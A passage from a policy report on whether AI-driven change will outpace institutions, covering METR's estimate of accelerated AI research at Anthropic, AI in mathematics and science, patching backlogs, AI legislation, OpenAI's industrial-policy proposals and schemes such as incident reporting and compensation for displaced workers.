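The allowance for experiments is the least secure step because it is assumed rather than estimated. If a drug trial takes five years, a million extra researchers may not shorten it at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine made no progress. They also expect AI to design better experiments and to replace some of them with simulations.

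The average is less helpful for judging the strain on institutions. Ten years of progress in drugs or weapons could require dozens of new statutes, while a hundred years of progress in pure mathematics might require none. If AI mostly speeds up fields that don't need experiments, lawmakers would face a smaller cluster of shocks than "a century in a decade" suggests.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about what would not speed up along with technology. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. They suggest this would be much like technology keeping its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 American regulators held their meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was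 a rule requiring fifteen days' public notice, though officials also had the data to review.

The toy models from earlier show why this unevenness matters. If a technology takes 40 years to spread and a protective rule takes 20, people are exposed to the equivalent of five years of full use without the rule. If the technology spreads in four years and the rule still takes 20, exposure rises to 18 years. If the rule also comes ten times faster, exposure falls to six months. In the queue model, a legislature that can handle ten problems a decade can keep up with eight, but if 80 arrive, 70 are still waiting when the decade ends. Pace and simultaneity are hard to separate in this scenario because faster research makes the technologies arrive together.

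MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of "grand challenges" is very broad:

- AI systems that escape human control
- new weapons, including engineered diseases and swarms of tiny drones
- a few people using AI to seize or keep power
- one group making its values permanent
- rules for AI agents, and for any AI that turns out to be conscious
- claims to resources in space
- damage to people's ability to work out what is true

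The list also includes new competitive pressures, the effects of great abundance and problems nobody has yet thought of. Only the weapons and the space industry clearly involve technologies separate from AI. Most of the other items come from different uses of AI. Even on this view, AI alone would strain institutions before any wider cluster of technologies arrived.

### Something like a market or a bureaucracy

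In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AI with institutions instead of machines. They define a social technology as a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. Markets and bureaucracies are older examples.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to prices, election results and figures for national output, which summarise what a great many people know or want but lose most of the detail. A baker can respond to the price of flour without knowing anything about the harvest. Similarly, a language model condenses the writing of millions of people, so someone who asks it for a recipe is drawing on what many cooks have written.

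Farrell and Shalizi see AI as a further stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago. They expect its effects to come from collisions between imperfect technology and complicated social systems. In this report's terms, that is mostly a claim about interaction. For example, if applicants use AI to write to a benefits office and the office uses AI to read their letters, the right rule for one side depends on what the other is doing.

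The comparison is illuminating but hard to test. Farrell and Shalizi think the consequences of AI are impossible to predict, so hardly any evidence could count against their view. They also concentrate on language models, and say that this downplays scientific uses such as protein folding, which matter most to MacAskill and Moorhouse. They describe models as producing text that loosely resembles reasoning, which fits badly with the fact that models now prove previously unproved theorems. That doesn't undermine their argument that AI changes how people deal with one another, since a model can do that and also be good at mathematics.

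### How fast was AI improving in late 2026?

The best evidence on pace is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

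METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models rests largely on an index that combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the models' scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR could not tell whether this was because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models were less closely tuned to the tests.

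METR also tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without that help, instead of doubling. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

A doubling could lead to much faster progress. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress will keep accelerating by itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubled performance,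 the next raised it by half and the one after by less, the acceleration would soon fade. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes that AI would break with the historical pattern if systems materially improved themselves without human oversight. The METR finding does not meet that condition, because Anthropic's researchers still direct the work. The finding is strong evidence about the pace of AI progress but weak evidence about whether AI is many technologies arriving at once, since a single technology can also improve faster.

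Institutions may also be slow to notice such changes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure.

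### Proofs and experiments

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI speeding up a whole field. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months. That annual rate is about sixteen times the previous record of four in a year.

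Mathematicians need no laboratory, and computers can check their proofs. OpenAI's proof was in a computer-verifiable form one day after the models found it. MacAskill and Moorhouse correctly predicted in March 2025 that mathematics would be among the fields to speed up most.

Ideas are harder to check in other sciences. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

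Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably cite this survey in support of their speed limits, but science can speed up even as the queue of untested ideas grows. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a year can test half of 20 ideas. If it has 200 ideas, it still runs ten experiments, but it can choose the ten most promising, so it may discover more. The gain depends on whether AI can identify the promising ideas, which the survey did not measure.

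Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Results like these can become outdated quickly, as Quanta Magazine's account of AI in mathematics suggests. Its reporter began work in late 2025 expecting to find a niche tool, but by early 2026 had concluded that fundamental change was coming.

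Mathematicians have already begun to adapt their own institutions. The Harvard CMSA summit's *Proofs and Prompts* (2026) came out of a two-day meeting of 32 mathematicians in October. One working group discussed how the profession evaluates, produces and publishes research, and another discussed formalisation, the rewriting of proofs so that computers can check them. Formalisation spares referees much of the work of finding errors, but someone still has to decide which of many correct results are worth reading. This early response came within months, although a profession that can change its own habits has an easier task than a legislature.

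So far, the idea that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade has its best support in mathematics, while the idea that organisations limit the speed of change has better support in laboratory science. Neither idea's main prediction, which concerns the whole economy, has been tested.

### Too many patches

Software security may be an example of AI overloading a shared bottleneck. AI has become good at finding flaws in programs, and engineers have to test and install a correction, or patch, for each one. The people who test patches for a hospital or an airline usually maintain other systems too.

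In November 2026 the Associated Press reported on a week of outages at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. The link to AI is indirect, because organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patches can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching.

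The mechanism is plausible, though one outage with that explanation is thin evidence. Suppose a team takes a day on average to test each patch and patches arrive at random. In Kingman's formula, with the coefficients of variation for testing times and the times between arrivals both set to 1, the average wait is four days when the team is busy 80 per cent of the time and nineteen days at 95 per cent. Since an attacker could exploit a known flaw during those nineteen days, managers have good reason to cut testing short. AI alone could create this queue by finding old flaws faster than people can safely repair them.

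### How widely people use AI, and how much lawmakers have to do

More than a billion people now use AI, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It took 47 years from the first power station for 68 per cent of American homes to have electricity. In surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55 per cent of working-age American adults had used generative AI by August 2025, up from about 45 per cent a year earlier. But they used it for only 5.7 per cent of working hours.

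Supporters of Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the hours people spend using AI, while critics can cite the number of users. Both measures matter to institutions, but for different problems. A chatbot can harm a teenager after a few weeks of use at home, whereas large changes in employment probably require firms to reorganise first. Hours of use may also have become a worse measure since 2025, because AI agents can now work unattended for long periods.

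Lawmakers have responded quickly by historical standards. Every American state considered AI bills in its 2025 session, and 38 states adopted about a hundred measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. California required the largest developers to publish safety plans, and Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy. These measures dealt with quite different problems, but the same legislators had to consider all of them. The number of bills is a poor measure of overload, however, because many are copies of one another and most never pass.

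Existing law sometimes allowed a response within months. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. The authority was applying a general privacy law, much as British judges had applied telegraph law to the telephone.

New law took longer. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The rules for many high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules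 to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

One reason for the proposed delay was that the committees writing the technical standards were behind schedule. Companies in many industries were waiting for the same standards, so the committees were a shared bottleneck. But large companies had also lobbied for a delay, and some governments wanted lighter rules to help European firms compete.

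### What is different from 1870 to 1914?

AI differs from the earlier technologies in several ways that affect how far their history applies.

| | 1870 to 1914 | AI | Likely effect on institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it spreads | New wires, tracks and roads | Phones, computers and networks that people already have | Less time before a technology is in common use |
| Who supplies it | Many manufacturers and local utilities, with some national giants | A few developers of the strongest models | Fewer firms to supervise, each with more influence |
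| Work affected most | Manual work | Writing, programming, research and office work | Direct effects on the people who draft and apply rules |
| Use by institutions | Faster communication and record-keeping | Help with reading, drafting and analysis | More capacity, and possibly more work |

A tram or telephone company needed a council's permission to use the streets, and the council could set conditions before the first customer signed up. An AI company can release a model in every town on the same day without asking any council. Councils still decide whether to allow data centres, but refusing one doesn't keep the model out of local homes and schools. Makrehchi argues that accidents with AI can now spread around the world in hours, so oversight has to work at a similar speed.

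Having few suppliers makes AI somewhat easier to regulate. A regulator who persuades a handful of companies to fix a fault can protect most users at once, which no inspector of factory boilers could do. Makrehchi finds the same pattern of concentrated production and wide use in personal computers, the internet and mobile phones. But concentration also has a drawback, as Glaeser and Shleifer's model of large firms shows, because a company with a billion customers can spend far more on resisting a rule than a local gas works could. The concentration may not last, since some developers publish models that anyone can download and run. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could keep dangerous abilities out of rivals' hands, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.

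AI's effect on mental work could also change the politics. Handloom weavers had no vote when their earnings collapsed, but the lawyers, programmers and civil servants whose work AI affects have votes, professional bodies and experience dealing with governments. They may get help sooner than the weavers did, or they may use their influence to protect their jobs from competition that would benefit everyone else.

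Officials can also use AI themselves, which is probably the largest difference from the earlier period. AI could quickly have added up the figures that Carroll Wright's staff could not in the 1890s. Agencies would still have to reorganise around AI, as factory owners did around electric motors.

Faster officials do not guarantee shorter queues, because the people who deal with them also have AI and may use it to bring them more work. In the earlier model, problems reach the legislature at random, each takes a year's work, and the average wait is four years. If AI halves the work on each problem and nothing else changes, the wait falls to four months. If AI also doubles the number of problems, the wait is two years. If it triples the number instead, the queue grows without limit.

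## What does the record imply for planning an AI transition?

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a thirteen-page paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence. It cites the Progressive Era and the New Deal as evidence that democracies can respond to technological upheaval by building new institutions. Critics on the left and the right dispute that history, and several also doubt OpenAI's motives.

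### What OpenAI proposes

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary of the paper, lists eleven proposals for the economy and nine for safety. Workers would get a formal say in how their employers use AI, and would keep benefits such as health insurance and pensions when they changed jobs. Governments would rely more on taxing capital, because taxes on wages may bring in less. Unemployment pay, cash grants and training would expand automatically when disruption from AI passed a set threshold. The safety proposals include outside audits of the most capable models, a system for reporting accidents and near misses, and legal limits on how governments use AI.

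The most ambitious proposal is a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns to every citizen. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the paper leaves open how to finance it. Gardels reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain value hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value each year. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion, so its first payment would be about $21 billion, or $63 for each American. If OpenAI paid in new shares every year, the fund would own about 22 per cent of the company after ten years.

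OpenAI's own commitments are much smaller. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, offers research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using the company's models.

### Objections to the comparison

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, a newsletter essay, objects that workers won the New Deal through decades of bloodshed. In 1897 a sheriff's posse killed 19 unarmed miners at Lattimer, Pennsylvania. In 1914 the Colorado National Guard attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, and eleven children died. The essay complains that OpenAI never mentions collective bargaining, though the company wants what unions won, such as a voice at work and shorter hours.

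This objection is strong for union rights, which Congress guaranteed to most private employees only in 1935, over fierce opposition from employers. It is weaker for the Progressive Era. The main manufacturers' association endorsed workers' compensation, and some railway leaders wanted a federal commission. Strikes and lawsuits pressured employers then too, but some reforms passed peacefully once the old rules had become expensive for both sides.

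In *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute, Crews (2026) argues that the earlier reforms did harm by entrenching bureaucracy, and that separate regulators for communications, aviation and electricity made those industries rigid. Some evidence on electricity supports this view. Lyon and Wilson found that generating capacity grew more slowly under state commissions. But the federal campaign against Texas fever in cattle repaid its cost many times over, so the record does not support a general verdict on the reforms. Crews also cites the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages along the East Coast, as a sign that regulation made energy networks brittle. This is a poor example because federal cybersecurity guidance for pipelines was voluntary until after the attack.

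Other critics think the paper mainly serves OpenAI. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, compares the paper with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required audits and incident reports for the largest models. OpenAI now proposes both, but it opposed the bill and lobbied for a veto, which the governor issued. Salvaggio acknowledges that the company may have objected to the details, or to a state making the rules.

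*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a similar complaint from Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI. Calvin welcomed the ideas on auditing and incident reporting but pointed to Leading the Future, a political fund whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund has campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law.

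A proposal can be good even if it benefits those who propose it, as workers' compensation benefited employers and insurers. Whether a company supports or fights a particular bill is better evidence of its intentions than a list of ideas.

### Two popes on work and machines

Pope Leo XIV has drawn on the same period. He signed his encyclical on protecting the human person in the time of AI on 15 May 2026 (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). That was 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his letter on capital and labour.

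In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII blamed workers' misery partly on the lack of an institution to replace the old craft guilds, which had disappeared in the previous century. Without one, each worker faced his employer alone. Leo XIII rejected socialism but thought the state must step in when a class of people suffered harm that nothing else could prevent, and do no more than the remedy required. He held that wages must be enough to support a thrifty worker, even if the worker had agreed to less. He preferred to leave the details of hours and safety to boards and associations rather than officials, and he considered workers' unions the most important associations.

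Leo XIII also wanted as many workers as possible to own property, and he expected them to save for land out of decent wages. OpenAI's wealth fund has a similar aim, but it would also pay people whose labour no longer earned much. Families who owned land could fall back on it in a dispute with an employer or a government, whereas families living on the fund would depend on whoever set the payments.

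In October 2026, Leo XIV told AI scientists that people already know many of the ethical principles for AI and now need institutions to apply them, according to Catholic World News. After Leo XIII set out principles for the treatment of workers in his 1891 encyclical Rerum Novarum, institutions to apply them came slowly. Even Italy, which surrounds the Vatican, did not ban night work for women until 1907.

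### If problems are waiting for the same few people

The right remedy depends on what causes the delay. If legislatures, courts and experts have more to do than they can manage, governments should add capacity. Congress did so in 1891, when it created the appeals courts to relieve the Supreme Court.

AI testing may have a similar shortage. OpenAI wants governments to encourage a network of auditors. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one plan for overseeing the most advanced models, warns that the plan's main requirements rely on tests and certified assessors that do not yet exist.

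By a rough estimate, a country might need five or six teams of auditors. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data took eleven weeks. If five developers each released four important models a year, and each model needed a review of that length, the work would keep 4.2 teams busy all year. Five teams would be busy 85 per cent of the time and six about 70 per cent, so waits for a review would be considerably shorter with six. Assuming each team costs $5 million a year, six would cost $30 million. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

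If a law demands audits before there are enough auditors, regulators must either delay AI releases or accept superficial reports. Britain's Parliament created a similar shortage in 1833, when it assigned four inspectors to about 4,000 mills. Legislators could instead require incident reports immediately and require more audits as auditors become available.

Technology-neutral rules also save administrative capacity, because officials don't need a new law for each product. Portable benefits are a current example, since they help people who change jobs for any reason. But a general rule can be a poor fit for a new machine, as Britain's red-flag law was for motor cars, or it can be vague, like the Hague rule against unnecessary suffering.

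Extra staff will not help much when a reform is waiting for votes. The appeals courts themselves waited fifteen years for theirs.

### If the technology moves too fast

Governments can respond to rapid technological change by slowing a technology down. The Berne ban on white phosphorus matches is a precedent for restricting a product, and it worked partly because it covered imports. OpenAI suggests audits before release for a narrow set of models that could threaten national security. An eleven-week audit would delay a model's benefits as well as its harms, which could be a serious loss if the model were good at designing drugs. A foreign rival might also release a similar model in the meantime, and customs officers can't block downloads the way they could block imported matches.

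Lawmakers can also decide on a response in advance and have a measurement trigger it. From 1875 Parliament let some London gas companies pay higher dividends for each penny they took off the price of gas. That rule kept working as gas became cheaper, while the fixed maximum in Cleveland soon had no effect. OpenAI's expanding safety net uses the same principle.

The earlier formula for exposure, L² ÷ 2T, shows roughly how much it helps to have a law already in place. If a kind of AI spreads through offices in ten years and Congress takes six years to pass a law protecting office workers, they go without protection for the equivalent of 1.8 years of full use. If instead an existing law takes effect once 20 per cent of offices use the AI, and officials need six months to confirm the figure, exposure falls to about 0.3 years.

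*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* takes automatic triggers for aid seriously but criticises OpenAI for naming no measure, threshold or source of money. Crews doubts that such aid would ever phase out. American unemployment insurance is a counterexample. Since 1970 a joint federal and state programme has paid benefits for longer in states with high unemployment, and the extra weeks stop when the rate falls.

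That programme also shows how a trigger can fail. Under its basic formula, extra benefits start only when a state's rate of insured unemployment is at least 5 per cent and at least 20 per cent above its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. If the rate rose steadily from 4.0 to 5.6 per cent over four years, it would finish only 12 per cent above that average, and the extra benefits would never start. The formula suits a sudden recession much better than a gradual loss of office jobs.

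If an overly sensitive trigger set off a false alarm, sending $5,000 each to two million people would cost $10 billion, although people who had lost their jobs for some other reason would still need help.

### If companies can block or bend the rules

More auditors and better triggers will achieve little if the companies they affect can weaken them. Early safeguards included the ban on members of the Interstate Commerce Commission owning railway shares and the Pendleton Act's protection against political dismissal. An AI regulator could have similar protections, including a budget fixed for several years and a waiting period before its staff could join a company they had supervised. These rules would cost little beyond the higher salaries needed to attract staff despite the waiting period.

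Protecting officials does not reduce pressure on legislators. The political group Leading the Future began in 2025 with more than $100 million. The largest fine under SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires big developers to publish safety plans, is $1 million per violation. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, nobody would spend $100 million to avoid a fine of that size. The donors more likely care about many future laws, which the model leaves out. Such spending would be hard to limit because the Supreme Court has, since 1976, treated limits on independent political spending as restrictions on free speech.

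The Roosevelt Institute's *From Safety Net to Power Base* recommends a broader approach. It argues that the New Deal combined social insurance, market regulation and public services to give poor people more power, whereas later governments came to treat the safety net as a set of anti-poverty programmes. One public service for AI would be a computing centre for researchers and small companies, like the one included in California's SB 1047. A centre able to train a leading model would cost billions of dollars. Crews argues that partnerships between government and industry tend to favour a few dominant firms, and would expect such a centre to entangle the two further.

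Regulators who are independent of companies may also be beyond voters' control. Japan's professional officials were slow to protect the young women in its cotton mills, who had no vote. American states with strong unions adopted workers' compensation sooner, so giving employees a formal say over AI at work would probably achieve more if they could also bargain collectively.

### An example: paying people who lose their jobs to AI

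Suppose an insurance clerk earning $50,000 a year loses her job when her employer starts using AI to process claims. After six months out of work, she finds a job that pays $40,000. A no-fault scheme might pay two-thirds of her old wage while she looks for work, or about $16,700. It might then provide wage insurance by paying half the difference between her old and new wages for two years, or another $10,000. She would receive about $26,700 without having to prove that her employer had done anything wrong.

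The analogy with workers' compensation holds up to this point. Her employer may have had good reasons to buy the software, so asking who was at fault would not help her. A fixed payment is also quick, and companies can budget for it. If 2 per cent of employees on her salary lost their jobs this way each year, and each received the same payment, the cost would be $533 per employee. That is 1.1 per cent of pay, close to the 1.19 per cent for accident benefits in New Jersey manufacturing.

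It is harder to establish that AI caused a job loss than that a saw caused an injury, which happens at a known time and place. If an insurance company adopts AI and cuts thirty jobs in a year when it also loses customers, nobody can say which of the thirty would have gone anyway. If the customers left for a rival with better AI, some of the staff lost their jobs to AI that their employer never bought. The count of jobs cut also leaves out graduates whom the company would otherwise have hired. The reported cause may also depend on who pays compensation. Employers would seldom blame AI for a dismissal if they had to pay, but they might blame it for nearly every dismissal if AI developers paid.

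The United States has tried a test of this kind. From 1962, Trade Adjustment Assistance offered money and training to people who lost their jobs to imports. Applicants had to show that tariff cuts were the major cause of the increase in imports, and officials approved no group of workers until 1969. Congress loosened the test in 1974, but the programme's authority to accept new groups lapsed in 2022.

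The clerk's loss is easy to measure because tax records would show her old and new pay. It is much harder to measure what AI developers should contribute. Digital Watch's *AI industrial policy questions control over power, wealth and governance* points out that people and AI often produce something together, so officials would struggle to enforce a tax on AI's share.

**Insurability.** Insurers could cover factory accidents because an accident in one mill rarely made one in another mill more likely. An insurer covering 100,000 workers, each with an independent 2 per cent risk of an accident each year, would expect 2,000 claims a year and would almost always receive between 1,850 and 2,150. A new AI model could displace people in thousands of offices at once. Suppose 1 per cent of workers lose their jobs in nine years out of ten, and 11 per cent in the tenth. The average is still 2 per cent,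 but the tenth year brings 11,000 claims. At $26,700 each, those claims would cost about $290 million, while premiums set to cover the average number of claims would bring in $53 million. A government would probably have to back the fund, as the US federal government lends to states whose unemployment funds run out.

The analogy between workers' compensation and a scheme for workers displaced by AI is weakest politically. Employers came to support workers' compensation largely to escape lawsuits. An American employer that replaces a clerk with AI usually has no lawsuit to fear, so it would pay for the new scheme and get little in return.

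AI developers might have more reason to bargain. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* estimates that opponents have blocked or delayed about $162 billion of AI projects, and developers might pay for public goodwill as employers once paid to avoid juries. But residents who object to a data centre because of their electricity bills may still object after an insurance clerk who loses work to AI is compensated.

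A better scheme would pay people who lose their jobs whatever the cause, as British employers have had to do for long-serving staff whose jobs disappear since 1965. Between 2021 and 2023, about 2.6 million people in the United States lost jobs they had held for at least three years because an employer closed, moved or cut back. Paying $26,700 to each of the roughly 870,000 people affected per year would cost about $23 billion annually, less whatever they already receive in unemployment pay. Altman's levy would raise nearly as much from OpenAI alone, but in shares, which the government would have to sell to pay anyone. If AI increased these job losses fivefold, the cost would rise to about $116 billion a year.

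This design would also pay some people who would soon have found equally good work. Wage insurance reduces that waste because it pays only people who take a job that pays less than their old one. The version in Trade Adjustment Assistance was open to workers aged 50 and over. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in 2024 that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. Workers might still bear much of the cost through lower wages, as coal miners did under workers' compensation.

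### Which advice holds under all three diagnoses?

A government that can't tell which diagnosis is right should start with measures that would help under any of them. The ratings below are judgements based on the historical record, and nobody has tested them on AI.

| Advice | Too many problems at once | Too much speed | Unequal power | Holds under all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire more officials and auditors | Shortens the queue | Helps somewhat | Does little if companies can influence them | No |
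| Slow deployment | Spreads out the work | Gives lawmakers time | Powerful companies may win exemptions | No |
| Set automatic triggers | Saves legislators' time later | Brings help sooner | Opponents can raise the threshold or cut the money | No |
| Write technology-neutral rules | Saves work on each new product | Covers new products at once | Reformers have to win fewer separate fights | Yes, if the rules are clear enough to enforce |
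| Protect regulators' jobs and budgets | Keeps experienced staff | Keeps a team ready | Makes pressure less effective | Yes, if they still answer to elected politicians |
| Require incident reports | Shows officials what is urgent | Reveals harm sooner | Gives critics evidence | Yes, if outsiders can see enough of them |

Incident reporting is probably the easiest measure to adopt first. In 1901 Congress required railways to report accidents to the Interstate Commerce Commission every month. In 1910 it barred the use of these reports in lawsuits for damages, which gave railways less reason to hide what had happened. California's SB 53 already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

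A company may still describe an incident as minor or fail to report it, so officials need the power to check its records. Companies will probably admit more if their reports are confidential and can't be used against them, but someone harmed by an AI system may need those reports to prove a claim.
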